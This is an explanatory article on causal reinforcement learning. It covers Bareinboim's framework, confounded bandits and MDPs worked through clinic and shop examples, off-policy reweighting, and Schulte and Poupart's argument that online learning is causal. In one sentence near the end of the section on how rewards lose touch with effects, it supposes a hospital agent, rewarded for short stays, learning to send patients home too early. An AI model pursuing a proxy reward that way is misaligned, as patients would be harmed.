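# Causal inference in reinforcement learning: when rewards measure the effect of actions, and Bareinboim's proposals for joining the two fields

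## What are the two fields, and what does Bareinboim propose?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Causal inference is a set of methods for working out what an action changes, often from data that did not come from an experiment. These methods are used in statistics, computer science, economics and epidemiology. Since 2015, Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist who directs the Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Columbia University, and various co-authors have argued that the two fields belong in one framework, which he calls causal reinforcement learning.

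### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes something about the environment (the state), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for picking an action based on what the agent observes. It can specify one action or give each action a probability. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

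The simplest version is the bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine. The agent faces a few options, or arms, whose average rewards it does not know, and it chooses one per round. Nothing it does in one round affects the next. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a clinic as their example: patients with a chronic disease arrive one at a time, there are two treatments, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The agent has to spend some patients on finding out which treatment is better, and every patient who gets the worse one is a cost. Regret adds up that cost. If $\mu_x$ is the average reward of arm $x$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best arm, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

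$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{x_t}.$$

With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In most real problems, though, today's action changes tomorrow's situation. A shop manager looks at the stock, decides whether to reorder and books a profit, and the next day's stock depends on the decision. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a sequential decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how things got there. Here the agent has to care about later rewards as well as the immediate one, which is what the notion of value captures. The value of taking action $x$ in state $s$, and following policy $\pi$ from then on, is

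$$Q_\pi(s,x) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\,Y_{i+j}\ \Big|\ S_i=s,\ X_i=x\Big],$$

where $Y$ is the reward, $X$ the action, $S$ the state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (At $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady reward of 1 a day is worth 10 in total.) The sum has a convenient property: the value today equals the expected reward today plus $\gamma$ times the expected value tomorrow. This is the Bellman equation, and many learning algorithms amount to adjusting estimates of $Q$ until its two sides agree.

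An agent can learn online, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, or offline, from a fixed record of actions and rewards, usually someone else's. The policy that produced the record is called the behaviour policy, and it may belong to a doctor, a driver or an older program. Offline learning is most appealing where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues cite a survey of trials for drugs that the US regulator approved in 2015 and 2016, in which the median cost was $41,117 per patient.

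### What an action changes

People who went to the doctor on Monday are much more likely to be ill on Tuesday than people who stayed at home. An infection that started over the weekend caused both the visit and the illness on Tuesday, so the difference doesn't show that doctors make people ill.

A structural causal model writes this story down as equations. Let $X$ be the visit on Monday, $Y$ illness on Tuesday, and $U$ the infection:

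$$X \leftarrow f_X(U, U_X), \qquad Y \leftarrow f_Y(X, U, U_Y).$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and never the reverse. $U_X$ stands for everything else that affects whether someone goes (a free afternoon, a bus strike), and $U_Y$ for everything else that affects whether they are ill. Any such model has four components: the observed variables, the unobserved background factors, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Drawing values for the background factors from this distribution and evaluating the functions in order simulates one person's Monday and Tuesday. Repeating this many times simulates a population, including the correlations between its variables.

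Whether a factor is unobserved depends on the observer. The doctor knows about the infection, but an insurer whose files contain only visits and sick days does not. For the insurer, the infection $U$ is an unobserved confounder, which is a factor that the learner cannot see and that affects both the action and the outcome. It is also an unobserved confounder for a program that learns from a doctor's records without having seen what the doctor saw.

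Few people could write down the functions $f_X$ and $f_Y$, but drawing a causal diagram requires less knowledge. The diagram has a node for each observed variable, an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the function for the second, and a dashed two-headed arrow between two variables that share an unobserved cause. In the doctor example, there is an arrow from visit to illness and a dashed arrow between them. The arrow from visit to illness only allows for an influence, which may be helpful, harmful or nil. The diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence. Many different models therefore fit the same diagram. In the clinic example of Bareinboim and colleagues, flipping one sign in the recovery equation changes which treatment is best but leaves the diagram unchanged.

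The last piece is the intervention, written $do(X=x)$, which sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the model, this replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, if a burst pipe closes the doctor's surgery on Monday, nobody can visit, which is $do(X=0)$. The infections are still there, so just as many people are ill on Tuesday as if the surgery had been open, or more if seeing a doctor helps. By contrast, $P(Y \mid X=0)$ is the share of people ill on Tuesday among those who chose to stay at home. That share is low because most of them were already well. The two quantities can differ greatly, even though both describe illness on Tuesday after a Monday without a visit.

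An intervention can replace the equation for $X$ with a constant, a coin toss, or a rule such as "everyone over seventy goes". Replacing it with a rule or a coin toss, written $do(\pi)$, is what reinforcement learning calls deploying a policy. The function $f_X$, which governed the action before anyone intervened, is what it calls the behaviour policy. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement-learning models leave the action unspecified until the agent chooses it. A structural causal model also has an equation for how the person acting beforehand chose, including what that person knew and the agent does not.

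### Seeing, doing, imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels. A self-driving car can serve as the example agent.

The lowest level is seeing, or association, which covers questions of the form $P(y \mid x)$. For example, how likely is a queue around the bend, given that the brake lights ahead are on? Correlations are enough to answer that.

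Doing, or intervention, concerns $P(y \mid do(x))$, such as whether a car will avoid a collision if it brakes hard now. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with this kind of question, since choosing a policy means comparing the results of different actions.

The top level is imagining, or counterfactuals, such as asking whether a car avoided an accident because it braked hard. In symbols this is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under action $x$, given that the action was in fact $x'$ and the outcome $y'$. The doctor example shows why this needs its own level. A large trial could establish that visits cut illness by a tenth, but not whether a particular patient who went and recovered would have recovered at home anyway, because nobody observes the same patient on the same day both going and not going.

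Data from one level do not in general settle questions at a higher one. Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved this in 2020 as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost every structural causal model (the exceptions have measure zero), other models match it exactly at the lower level but differ from it at the higher one. In *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, Bareinboim (2020) explains that an agent therefore cannot infer how to act from passive observation alone. It also cannot use its own interventions alone to infer what would have happened had it acted differently.

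The theorem covers only what can be learned from data alone, without assumptions. An agent that also knows something about where the data came from, for instance that a coin flip decided who got which treatment, can use the data to infer the effects of actions. Offline learning is therefore still possible, but it requires a causal assumption from outside the data, whether or not anyone states it.

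Bareinboim and colleagues also show a less intuitive gap in the other direction. In an MDP, experimental data do not determine what a passive observer would have seen. An agent that sets every action itself learns what the actions do, but loses the evidence of what other people would have chosen and why. This makes it harder for agents to learn from one another's experience.

### The programme since 2015

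The first paper in this line of work was *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, which Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2015. It added a hidden common cause to the simplest reinforcement-learning problem. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), an early response, describes the 2015 paper's running example as a casino with drunk and sober gamblers, and its remedy as considering what the gambler was already inclined to do before choosing an action.

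Papers on single problems followed. In 2020 Bareinboim gathered them into a tutorial at ICML, another of the field's main conferences, and listed six tasks for the combined field. He then wrote a longer treatment, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, with Junzhe Zhang of Syracuse University and Sanghack Lee of Seoul National University. It came out as a technical report of the Columbia laboratory in December 2024, and they posted the monograph publicly under the same title in June 2026. The list of tasks has grown to nine on the programme's web page, CausalAI Lab's *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, and includes learning the diagram itself, carrying a policy over to a changed environment, and games between several agents. Other groups work under the same label, and surveys such as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cover their work.

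The monograph's opening statement that the two disciplines grew up with "virtually no interaction between them" is too strong, as its own references show. Medical statisticians have long used the Bellman equation to plan treatments in several stages. For the standard way of reweighting old records, discussed below, the monograph cites both statisticians of the 1970s and machine-learning researchers of the 2010s. It would be fairer to say that researchers in the two fields traded techniques but had no shared language for saying when the techniques are valid.

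Bareinboim and colleagues base that shared language on two observations. The first is that the analysis should explicitly represent the environment's causal mechanisms, both in full and as the agent understands them. The environment is a complete structural causal model, with every function and probability specified, but the agent never has more than a partial picture of it, typically a causal diagram. The second is that every structural causal model generates all three of Pearl's levels, so "data from the environment" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the agent was watching or acting.

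Calling the environment a structural causal model assumes little, because the definition is loose enough to cover any standard bandit or MDP. It is closer to a choice of notation than to a discovery. The risk lies in the diagram, which may come from a template (every bandit has the same one), from experts, or from algorithms that search data for a structure that fits. Some diagrams can be tested. If two variables have no arrow between them, the diagram may imply that they are independent once certain others are known, and the agent can check whether the data agree. The bandit diagram can't be tested this way, because it allows the action to influence the reward and a hidden factor to influence both, which makes it compatible with any data.

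### Four parts of a learning task

If the agent had the full model, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation, which the field calls planning. Since it does not, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a learning task by what the agent has instead. There are four entries:

1. the learning regime, meaning how the agent gathers data: by watching ("see") or by acting ("do");
2. the structural assumptions, such as a causal diagram;
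3. the policy space, a list of the actions the agent controls and, for each one, the variables it may consult before choosing;
4. the reward function, which turns outcomes into a score.

The true environment still determines each policy's score. The agent has to find the policy that would score best there, using only the four entries and the data they allow it to collect.

The third entry can change which policy is best, even when the environment stays the same. In one of the monograph's examples, a patient receives two treatments in succession, and the outcome is good only if the second treatment is the opposite of the patient's initial condition. Half of all patients start in each of the two conditions, and the later condition gives no information about the first. Any policy that can use only the current condition therefore succeeds half the time, while a policy that can also use the first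 condition can succeed every time.

Ordinary online learning has "do" in the first slot and nothing in the second. It can leave the second slot empty because, when the agent deploys its own policy, that policy replaces the model's equation for the action. The policy depends only on what the agent has observed and its own random draws, so the hidden factor may still affect the outcome but no longer affects the action. In the doctor example, using a coin flip to decide who visits breaks the link between infection and visit. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result as a lemma, and it is the formal reason why the randomised trial works. People who doubt that reinforcement learning needs any causal machinery also accept this result.

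Ordinary offline learning, which the monograph calls off-policy learning, has "see" in the first slot, and so it needs something in the second. What it needs is the assumption of no unmeasured confounder. This has two halves: the agent's record contains every observed variable that the behaviour policy consulted, and whatever else swayed the behaviour policy was noise unrelated to anything else in the system. Given that, the agent can evaluate a new policy without trying it. The usual method, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each recorded reward by

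$$\frac{\text{probability of the recorded action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the recorded action under the behaviour policy}}.$$

Suppose a doctor gave a drug to one in four patients of a certain kind, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient of that kind counts four times, and the untreated ones are not counted. If the doctor never gave the drug to such patients, there is nothing to reweight and the method fails. The weights are right only if patients of that kind were alike in everything that affected both the doctor's choice and their recovery. Bareinboim and colleagues call this assumption opaque and say it cannot be tested in practice. When it is false, the method still produces an estimate, which can make the wrong treatment look better.

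The 2020 tutorial defined off-policy learning slightly differently, as learning from other agents' experiments, in which the actions were already randomised. It treated learning from plain observation as a separate category. The two definitions agree in substance because a properly randomised experiment has no unmeasured confounder. The later one is more useful for judging real datasets, most of which are not experiments, because it states the assumption of no unmeasured confounders explicitly, so readers can challenge it.

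A third established task, causal identification, comes from causal inference. The agent watches, as in offline learning, but has a causal diagram instead of the blanket assumption. Sometimes the diagram is enough to make a policy's effect identifiable. This means that the agent could compute the effect from unlimited data of the kind available, and that every model that fits both the diagram and the data would give the same answer. An effect can be identifiable even when a hidden factor affects both action and reward.

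The table sets these three beside the four tasks that Bareinboim and colleagues present as new.

| Task | How the agent gathers data | Assumed structure | Policies allowed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learning | watching | no unmeasured confounder | over a fixed set of actions | known |
| Online learning | acting | none | over a fixed set of actions | known |
| Causal identification | watching | causal diagram | over a fixed set of actions | known |
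| Offline-to-online learning | watching, then acting | none | over a fixed set of actions | known |
| Where to intervene | acting | causal diagram | over any subset of the actions, including none | known |
| Counterfactual decisions | acting, after noting its own intention | none | may depend on the intended action | known |
| Causal imitation | watching | causal diagram | over a fixed set of actions | unknown |

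In offline-to-online learning, the agent starts with records that a hidden factor may have distorted, and tries to use them to shorten its own trial and error without inheriting the distortion. In where-to-intervene problems, the agent can adjust several things in a system and must work out which to set and which to leave alone. In counterfactual decisions, the agent notes what it was about to do and works out whether, given that inclination, another action would be better. This question belongs to Pearl's third level, and it makes sense when the inclination carries information the agent cannot get directly. In causal imitation, the agent copies an expert whose rewards it never sees, as when a car learns from recordings of human drivers. The problem is to tell when copying will match the expert's results, since the expert may have been reacting to things the recording left out.

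## When does an observed reward measure what the action caused?

If there is an unobserved confounder, the average reward that followed an action in someone else's records can differ from the average reward the action would cause. Bareinboim and colleagues show how large the difference can be with two examples, a clinic and a shop, that are small enough to work out by hand.

### A clinic whose records rank the treatments backwards

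Doctors at the clinic choose between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers. Everything depends on one number, the patient's age $U$, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctors know it. The learning agent does not, because privacy rules keep ages out of its data. The equations are

$$X \leftarrow \mathbb{1}\{U<0.8\}, \qquad Y \leftarrow \mathbb{1}\{U<0.4-0.2X\},$$

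where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. (The monograph leaves the coefficient 0.2 open. Any value between 0 and 0.4 produces the same reversal.) Treatment 1 never cures anyone whom treatment 0 would not, as a breakdown by age makes plain.

| Age $U$ | Share of patients | Doctors give | Recovers on treatment 0? | Recovers on treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
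| below 0.2 | 20% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 1 | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 1 | no | no |
| 0.8 and over | 20% | 0 | no | no |

Of the 80% of patients who get treatment 1, a quarter recover. Of the 20% who get treatment 0, none do. But if everyone got treatment 0, 40% would recover, and if everyone got treatment 1, only 20% would:

$$P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0)=0, \qquad P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)=0.25,$$
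$$P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}0))=0.4, \qquad P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))=0.2.$$

An agent that relies on the records picks the wrong treatment. Treatment 0 looks useless because the doctors gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't correct this. The doctors gave treatment 0 to one patient in five, so the method counts each of those patients five times, but their rewards are all zero, so the estimate is still zero.

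*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* sets out the general form of the error. For a state $s$, an action $x$ and a hidden factor $u$,

$$E[Y\mid s,x]=\sum_u E[Y\mid s,x,u]\,P(u\mid s,x),$$
$$E[Y\mid s,do(x)]=\sum_u E[Y\mid s,x,u]\,P(u\mid s).$$

The two sums contain the same rewards but weight them differently. The top line averages over people who got action $x$, and the bottom line over everyone in state $s$. In the clinic, patients below 0.4 make up 40% of all patients but none of those who got treatment 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that observing someone else's choice of action gives information about the hidden factor. An agent that chooses without access to that factor learns nothing about it from its own choice.

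Suppose the agent stops trying to rank the treatments and copies how often the doctors use each one, giving treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients. It cures $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.2=24\%$ of them, while the doctors cure 20%. The monograph makes the same comparison and concludes that the copier does worse, but it uses constants from a different version of the clinic, in which the doctors give each treatment to half the patients. With the equations above, the copier does better because the doctors know everyone's age and use it as badly as possible. The 20% they cure would recover on either treatment. Copying only how often an expert takes each action discards the expert's use of hidden information, which makes results worse only if the expert used that information well.

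### A shop whose records show no difference between actions

The shop adds time. Each day the stock $S$ is 1 (full) or 0 (empty), the manager either reorders ($X=1$) or doesn't ($X=0$), and the day's profit $Y$ is 1 or 0. Three hidden factors vary independently from day to day: a stocking error $U_1$, which equals 1 on 90% of days, and swings in demand $U_2$ and in prices $U_3$, each of which equals 1 on 10% of days. Write $\vee$ for "or" and $\oplus$ for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Then

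$$X \leftarrow S\oplus U_1,$$
$$Y \leftarrow S\oplus X\oplus U_1\oplus U_3,$$
$$S_{\text{next}} \leftarrow (S\vee X)\oplus U_1\oplus U_2.$$

The error $U_1$ enters all three equations, so the recorded actions, rewards and next states share an unobserved cause, which makes this a confounded MDP.

In the manager's records, $S\oplus X$ always equals $U_1$, so the two copies of $U_1$ in the profit equation cancel. This leaves $Y=U_3$, and profit averages 0.1 in every state and after every action. If an agent instead chooses $X$ from the stock level alone and matches the action to the state, $S\oplus X$ is 0 and $Y=U_1\oplus U_3$. This equals 1 when exactly one of $U_1$ and $U_3$ is 1, which has probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If the agent always takes the opposite action, profit averages 0.18. The same reasoning gives the chance of a full shelf the next day.

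| Stock | Order | Profit in the records | Profit under $do(x)$ | Full tomorrow, in the records | Full tomorrow, under $do(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always matches the action to the state earns $0.82/(1-0.9)=8.2$ in total, and the manager earns $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. The arithmetic is correct, though the best rule would be odd in a real shop: reorder when the shelf is already full. This happens because errors on nine days in ten reverse every sensible rule.

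An agent that planned from the records would find all policies tied, because all four recorded rewards are 0.1 and every policy therefore has a value of 1. The monograph prints 9 for each of these values, which would need a profit of 0.9 a day, and reports that the agent settles on the mismatching rule, although its own numbers don't favour that rule over any other. The shop's records therefore show no sign of a more than fourfold difference in what the agent can earn (0.82 a day against 0.18), whereas the clinic's records favour the wrong policy.

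The records also understate what every policy the agent could try would earn. Even the mismatching rule would earn 1.8 in total, more than the manager's 1. The manager places the wrong order every day, mismatching when there is an error and matching would have paid, and matching when there is no error and mismatching would have paid. The manager's profit therefore comes only from the price swings.

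Some agents use records to build a simulator of the environment and then plan inside it, an approach called model-based reinforcement learning. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that such a simulator can misrepresent what a new policy would do, because it reproduces the rewards and next states that occurred when the person who made the records chose the actions. In the shop, the simulator would get both the profits and the stock figures wrong, because the hidden error distorts both. The Bellman equation requires both as they would be under $do(x)$.

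### Why more data and the Markov property don't help

Could the agent tell from the records that something is wrong? Consider a second shop, where the manager orders as before ($X\leftarrow S\oplus U_1$), but profit is simply $U_3$, and tomorrow's stock is $(S\wedge X)\oplus U_2$, with $\wedge$ for "and". Here the stocking error affects the order and nothing else. The records of this shop match those of the original in every respect, including the 0.1 profit throughout and the recorded chances of a full shelf. But in this shop the order has no influence on profit, so no policy can earn more than 1 in total, while 8.2 is available in the original. (The monograph builds its second shop with a stock rule that ignores the order. That rule gives a 0.9 chance of a full shelf after a full day without an order, where the records have 0.1. The "and" repairs it.)

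Proposition 1 of the monograph generalises this. For any environment that fits the MDP diagram with hidden common causes, there is another that fits the same diagram and has the same recorded $P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,x_i)$ and $E[Y_i\mid s_i,x_i]$, but different $P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,do(x_i))$ and $E[Y_i\mid s_i,do(x_i)]$.

Proposition 2 states the converse, that two environments can respond identically to every intervention and still produce different records. In a third shop, the error again affects only the order, profit is $S\oplus X\oplus U_3$, tomorrow's stock is $(S\vee X)\oplus U_2$, and the demand and price swings now happen on 82% of days. An agent that experiments in this shop finds the same values of 0.82 and 0.18 as in the original. But the manager, who mismatches nine days in ten, would record an average profit of $0.9\times0.18+0.1\times0.82=0.244$ a day instead of 0.1.

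The word "any" in the propositions is slightly too strong. If the manager always took the same action in some state, the records for that state already show what the action does there. If an action's outcome never varies, no hidden factor can influence it. These cases are rare enough that the propositions are a fair guide to real data.

Collecting more records reduces the sampling error but not the bias. The recorded recovery rate for treatment 1 is centered on 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.015 for a thousand patients in the clinic and about 0.0015 for a hundred thousand. The true rate is 0.2, so the bias is 0.05 in both cases. For treatment 0, the estimate has no sampling error at any sample size but is still off by 0.4.

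Checking the Markov property does not show whether a reward measures what the action caused, because the property requires only that earlier days add nothing to a forecast once today's state and action are known. The shop's records satisfy it because the errors on different days are independent, and it also holds when an agent sets the orders. The shop therefore yields two valid MDPs, one from watching and one from acting. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) defines a confounded MDP as having hidden common causes at every step while still satisfying the Markov property.

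A hidden factor that persists, such as a patient's genes, is easier to notice. Earlier days carry information about it, so the Markov property can fail in the records. That failure can alert an analyst to the problem but doesn't solve it. Bareinboim and colleagues extend both propositions to partially observable problems, where the agent cannot see the state. If the stock level were hidden too, an agent that never reordered would earn 0.5 a day in the long run, but the records would still show 0.1.

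### No unmeasured confounding

Offline learning excludes such cases by assuming that there is no unmeasured confounder. This assumption requires that the records contain every observed variable the behaviour policy used, and that anything else that influenced the policy was noise unrelated to the rest of the system.

If both hold, then the recorded average is the effect. For a single decision in state $s$,

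$$P(y\mid s,do(x)) = P(y\mid s,x).$$

In a bandit, $s$ drops out. For a sequence of $H$ decisions, the expected total reward $R$ of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$E_\pi[R]=\sum_{\bar x,\bar s} E[R\mid \bar x,\bar s]\;P(\bar x,\bar s)\prod_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_i(x_i\mid s_i)}{P(x_i\mid \bar x_{i-1},\bar s_i)},$$

where a bar marks a whole history, such as all states up to decision $i$. This is inverse propensity weighting with one ratio per decision, multiplied together. Everything on the right comes either from the records or from the policy under test. The cost is that the ratios compound. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions at even odds ten times in a row, only one record in 1,024 follows a given fixed plan all the way through.

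The monograph's example is a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence. A doctor starts with behavioural therapy or medication, depending on the patient's condition. Two months later the doctor sees whether the patient has responded, and either continues or moves to an intensive combination of both. The assumption holds if the records contain the condition and the response, and nothing else linked to the outcome influenced the doctor's choices. Reweighting the records then gives an expected reward of 0.676 for the plan "behavioural therapy first, then the combination", the same as when the plan is deployed in the model.

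In the example, the first requirement fails if the learner's extract leaves out the patient's condition, even though nothing about the doctor or the patients has changed. The second fails if the doctor also responds to something unrecorded that affects later drinking.

Nobody can verify the assumption from the data. It holds in the second shop, where the order makes no difference and the recorded profits are the true effects, but it fails in the original shop. Because the two shops have identical records, any test that used only those records would give the same result for both.

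Recording the missing variable may not be enough to estimate an action's effect. In the clinic example, giving the agent the patients' ages removes the confounding, because only age influenced the doctors' choices. But no patient with an age below 0.8 ever got treatment 0, so the data contain no rewards from that treatment to reweight for them.

### How rewards lose touch with effects

Outside controlled settings, the average reward after an action can fail to measure the action's effect in four common ways, each corresponding to a different fault in the equations.

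The clinic and the shop both have hidden context (an unobserved confounder), which is often unavoidable. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that someone who only receives the data cannot control how the behaviour policy chose actions. Hidden context can also arise without human decision-makers. For example, a robot may learn from data gathered by another robot with better sensors, whose actions reflect things the learner will never see.

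The resulting bias can make an action look better or worse than it is. If doctors prescribe a new drug mainly to patients who have access to good healthcare, the drug looks better than it is. If they reserve an aggressive treatment for patients they sense are in serious trouble, the treatment looks worse, and may even appear harmful when it helps. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced randomised experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, worried about this bias. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, so a good harvest was weak evidence that the pesticide worked. Fisher's solution was to assign pesticide to plots at random.

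Sometimes an action isn't carried out as chosen, so the records contain the decision, but the reward depends on what was actually done. Suppose a pill raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, but only 60% of the patients who are prescribed it take it, and those patients are otherwise typical. The recovery rate among patients prescribed the pill will be 42%. The reward correctly measures the 12-point effect of prescribing the pill but understates the 20-point effect of taking it.

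Correcting for this by comparing the patients who took the pill with those who didn't can bring hidden context back in, for example if people stop taking pills when they feel worse. The shop combines both problems. Its manager tries to match the order to the stock, but an error reverses the order on nine days in ten. The best policy, matching every time, is what the manager would have done without the errors. The shop's records are misleading because the error that reverses the order also affects profit and stock directly. If it had affected only the order, the records would still have given the true effect of the orders as carried out.

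A third problem arises when people affect one another, which statisticians call interference. In the clinic, one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery, and an ordinary bandit makes the same assumption. Suppose 200 people in a town want one of its 100 taxis at rush hour, and a taxi app gives a random half of them a discount. Those with the discount book faster and take 70 of the taxis, leaving 30 for the others. The discount appears to raise the chance of a ride from 30% to 70%, yet giving it to all 200 people would still produce only 100 rides. Even with random assignment, the comparison doesn't predict what happens when everyone gets the discount, because each person's reward depends on whether other people get it too.

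Finally, a reward measures an action's effect only for the time and place where it was collected, because the effect depends on the mix of hidden factors in the population and on the mechanisms at work there. If a second clinic sees only patients with $U$ below 0.2, both treatments cure everyone, and the true rates of 0.4 and 0.2 from the first clinic no longer apply. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California that comes to associate a blue sky with safety. That association may be accurate throughout training but fail on a grey day elsewhere.

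Even when none of these faults is present, a reward might have come anyway. In the clinic's records, every patient who recovers on treatment 1 is below 0.2 and would have recovered on treatment 0 too. As in the doctor example, a trial cannot show whether an individual patient would have recovered anyway. A reward can also measure the wrong thing. If a hospital rewards its agent for short stays, a randomised trial can establish exactly how each treatment affects the length of stay, but the agent may still learn to send people home too early.

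## Does an agent that learns from its own actions need causal inference?

The clinic and shop records mislead an agent because someone else chose the actions in response to things the agent can't see. An agent that learns by trial and error chooses its own actions. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that, for such an agent, the ordinary averages computed in reinforcement learning already measure what its actions cause. They set out to prove this claim, which they think many reinforcement-learning researchers find intuitive.

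### From acting to effects

Their argument starts from the fact that a reward comes after the action and so can't have caused it. If the recorded rewards give a wrong estimate of the action's effect, some earlier factor must have influenced both the action and the reward.

In online learning, the agent that learns is also the agent that acts, so it has observed every input to its policy. Schulte and Poupart call this condition observation-equivalence. It holds even if the agent acts on one policy while learning about another. For example, many agents explore by choosing actions at random a small share of the time and following their current best policy otherwise. This exploring policy uses the same inputs as the best policy. The condition also holds for an agent that stores its experience and relearns from it later, because its older policies used those inputs too.

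The agent has therefore observed every cause of its action except its own random draws, which affect nothing else, so there is no unobserved confounder.

The last step is a lemma. If $o$ contains every observed cause of the action $x$, then

$$P(y\mid o,x)=P(y\mid o,do(x)).$$

As with the two sums in the previous section, the two sides could differ only in how they weight a hidden factor $u$. The left side weights it by $P(u\mid o,x)$ and the right side by $P(u\mid o)$. These weights are equal if the policy picks $x$ using only $o$ and a random draw.

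The result extends from single rewards to long-run value. The Bellman equation computes $Q$ from the probabilities of rewards and next states, so if those are correct under $do(x)$, $Q$ is too. When part of the environment is hidden, Schulte and Poupart replace the state with the agent's current observation and its belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part given everything the agent has seen and done. The agent doesn't need a causal diagram in either case.

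### A coach and a player

Their running example is a hockey player who may be healthy or injured, and close to the goal or far from it. The goalkeeper may also be healthy or injured. These three conditions are independent, and each possible value has a probability of 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured.

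A coach in the stands can see where a player is, but not whether the player is injured. Half of the shots from close range go in, because only healthy players shoot and half of the goalkeepers are injured. If the coach orders a shot whenever a player is close, the half of players who are injured will shoot too. A goal requires both a healthy player and an injured goalkeeper, so the probability of a goal is then $1/2\times1/2=1/4$.

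| Learner | What the learner knows | Shots that score in the records | Shots that score under $do(\text{shoot})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | close and healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coach | close | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In their slides *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a story about a real coach, Rick Tocchet of the Vancouver Canucks. He notices that the Edmonton Oilers score on half of their close shots, so he tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. His players score on a quarter of these shots, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse than the Oilers.

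The error also affects longer plans. Suppose the coach considers having players shoot half the time when they are close, and a team that holds back keeps its position with probability 1/2. With the recorded scoring rate of 1/2, the plan's value satisfies $V=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14V$, so $V=1/3$. With the true rate of 1/4, it satisfies $V=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac14V$, so $V=1/6$. A coach who relied on the recorded rate would therefore expect twice as many goals as the plan would produce.

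The player sees no gap, but never shoots while injured, so the player's experience includes no such shots to average. The lemma equates two quantities only for actions that the agent sometimes takes. An online agent can get the missing data by trying the action, so exploration matters even when nothing is confounded.

### Which settings are safe?

Schulte and Poupart use the same test, whether the learner sees what the actor saw, to sort the standard settings of reinforcement learning.

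| Setting | Do recorded averages measure effects? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the policy that produced the data | yes | it is the same policy, so it has the same inputs |
| Online learning, including from stored experience | yes | the learner carried out the behaviour policy itself |
| Full observability, such as records of Go games | yes | nothing about the environment is hidden |
| Offline learning about a new policy, with part of the state hidden | not in general | the actor may have seen more than the learner |

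The Go entry is open to doubt. Both players can see the whole board, but they can't see each other's skill, which affects both the choice of move and how well a player follows it up. In a collection of human games, the share of wins after a move therefore partly reflects the skill of the players who tend to choose it. Including skill in the state would solve this, but then the state would no longer be fully observed.

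The published version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) puts less weight on the word "online". Its key question is now whether the learner could itself carry out the behaviour policy, given what it observes. This is a better test because a learner can pass it with someone else's data. *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* outlines Briglia's doctoral project, which starts from much the same boundary. Briglia writes that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly with full observability, on-policy interaction and online learning, and that outside these conditions its policies become brittle, especially when several agents are involved.

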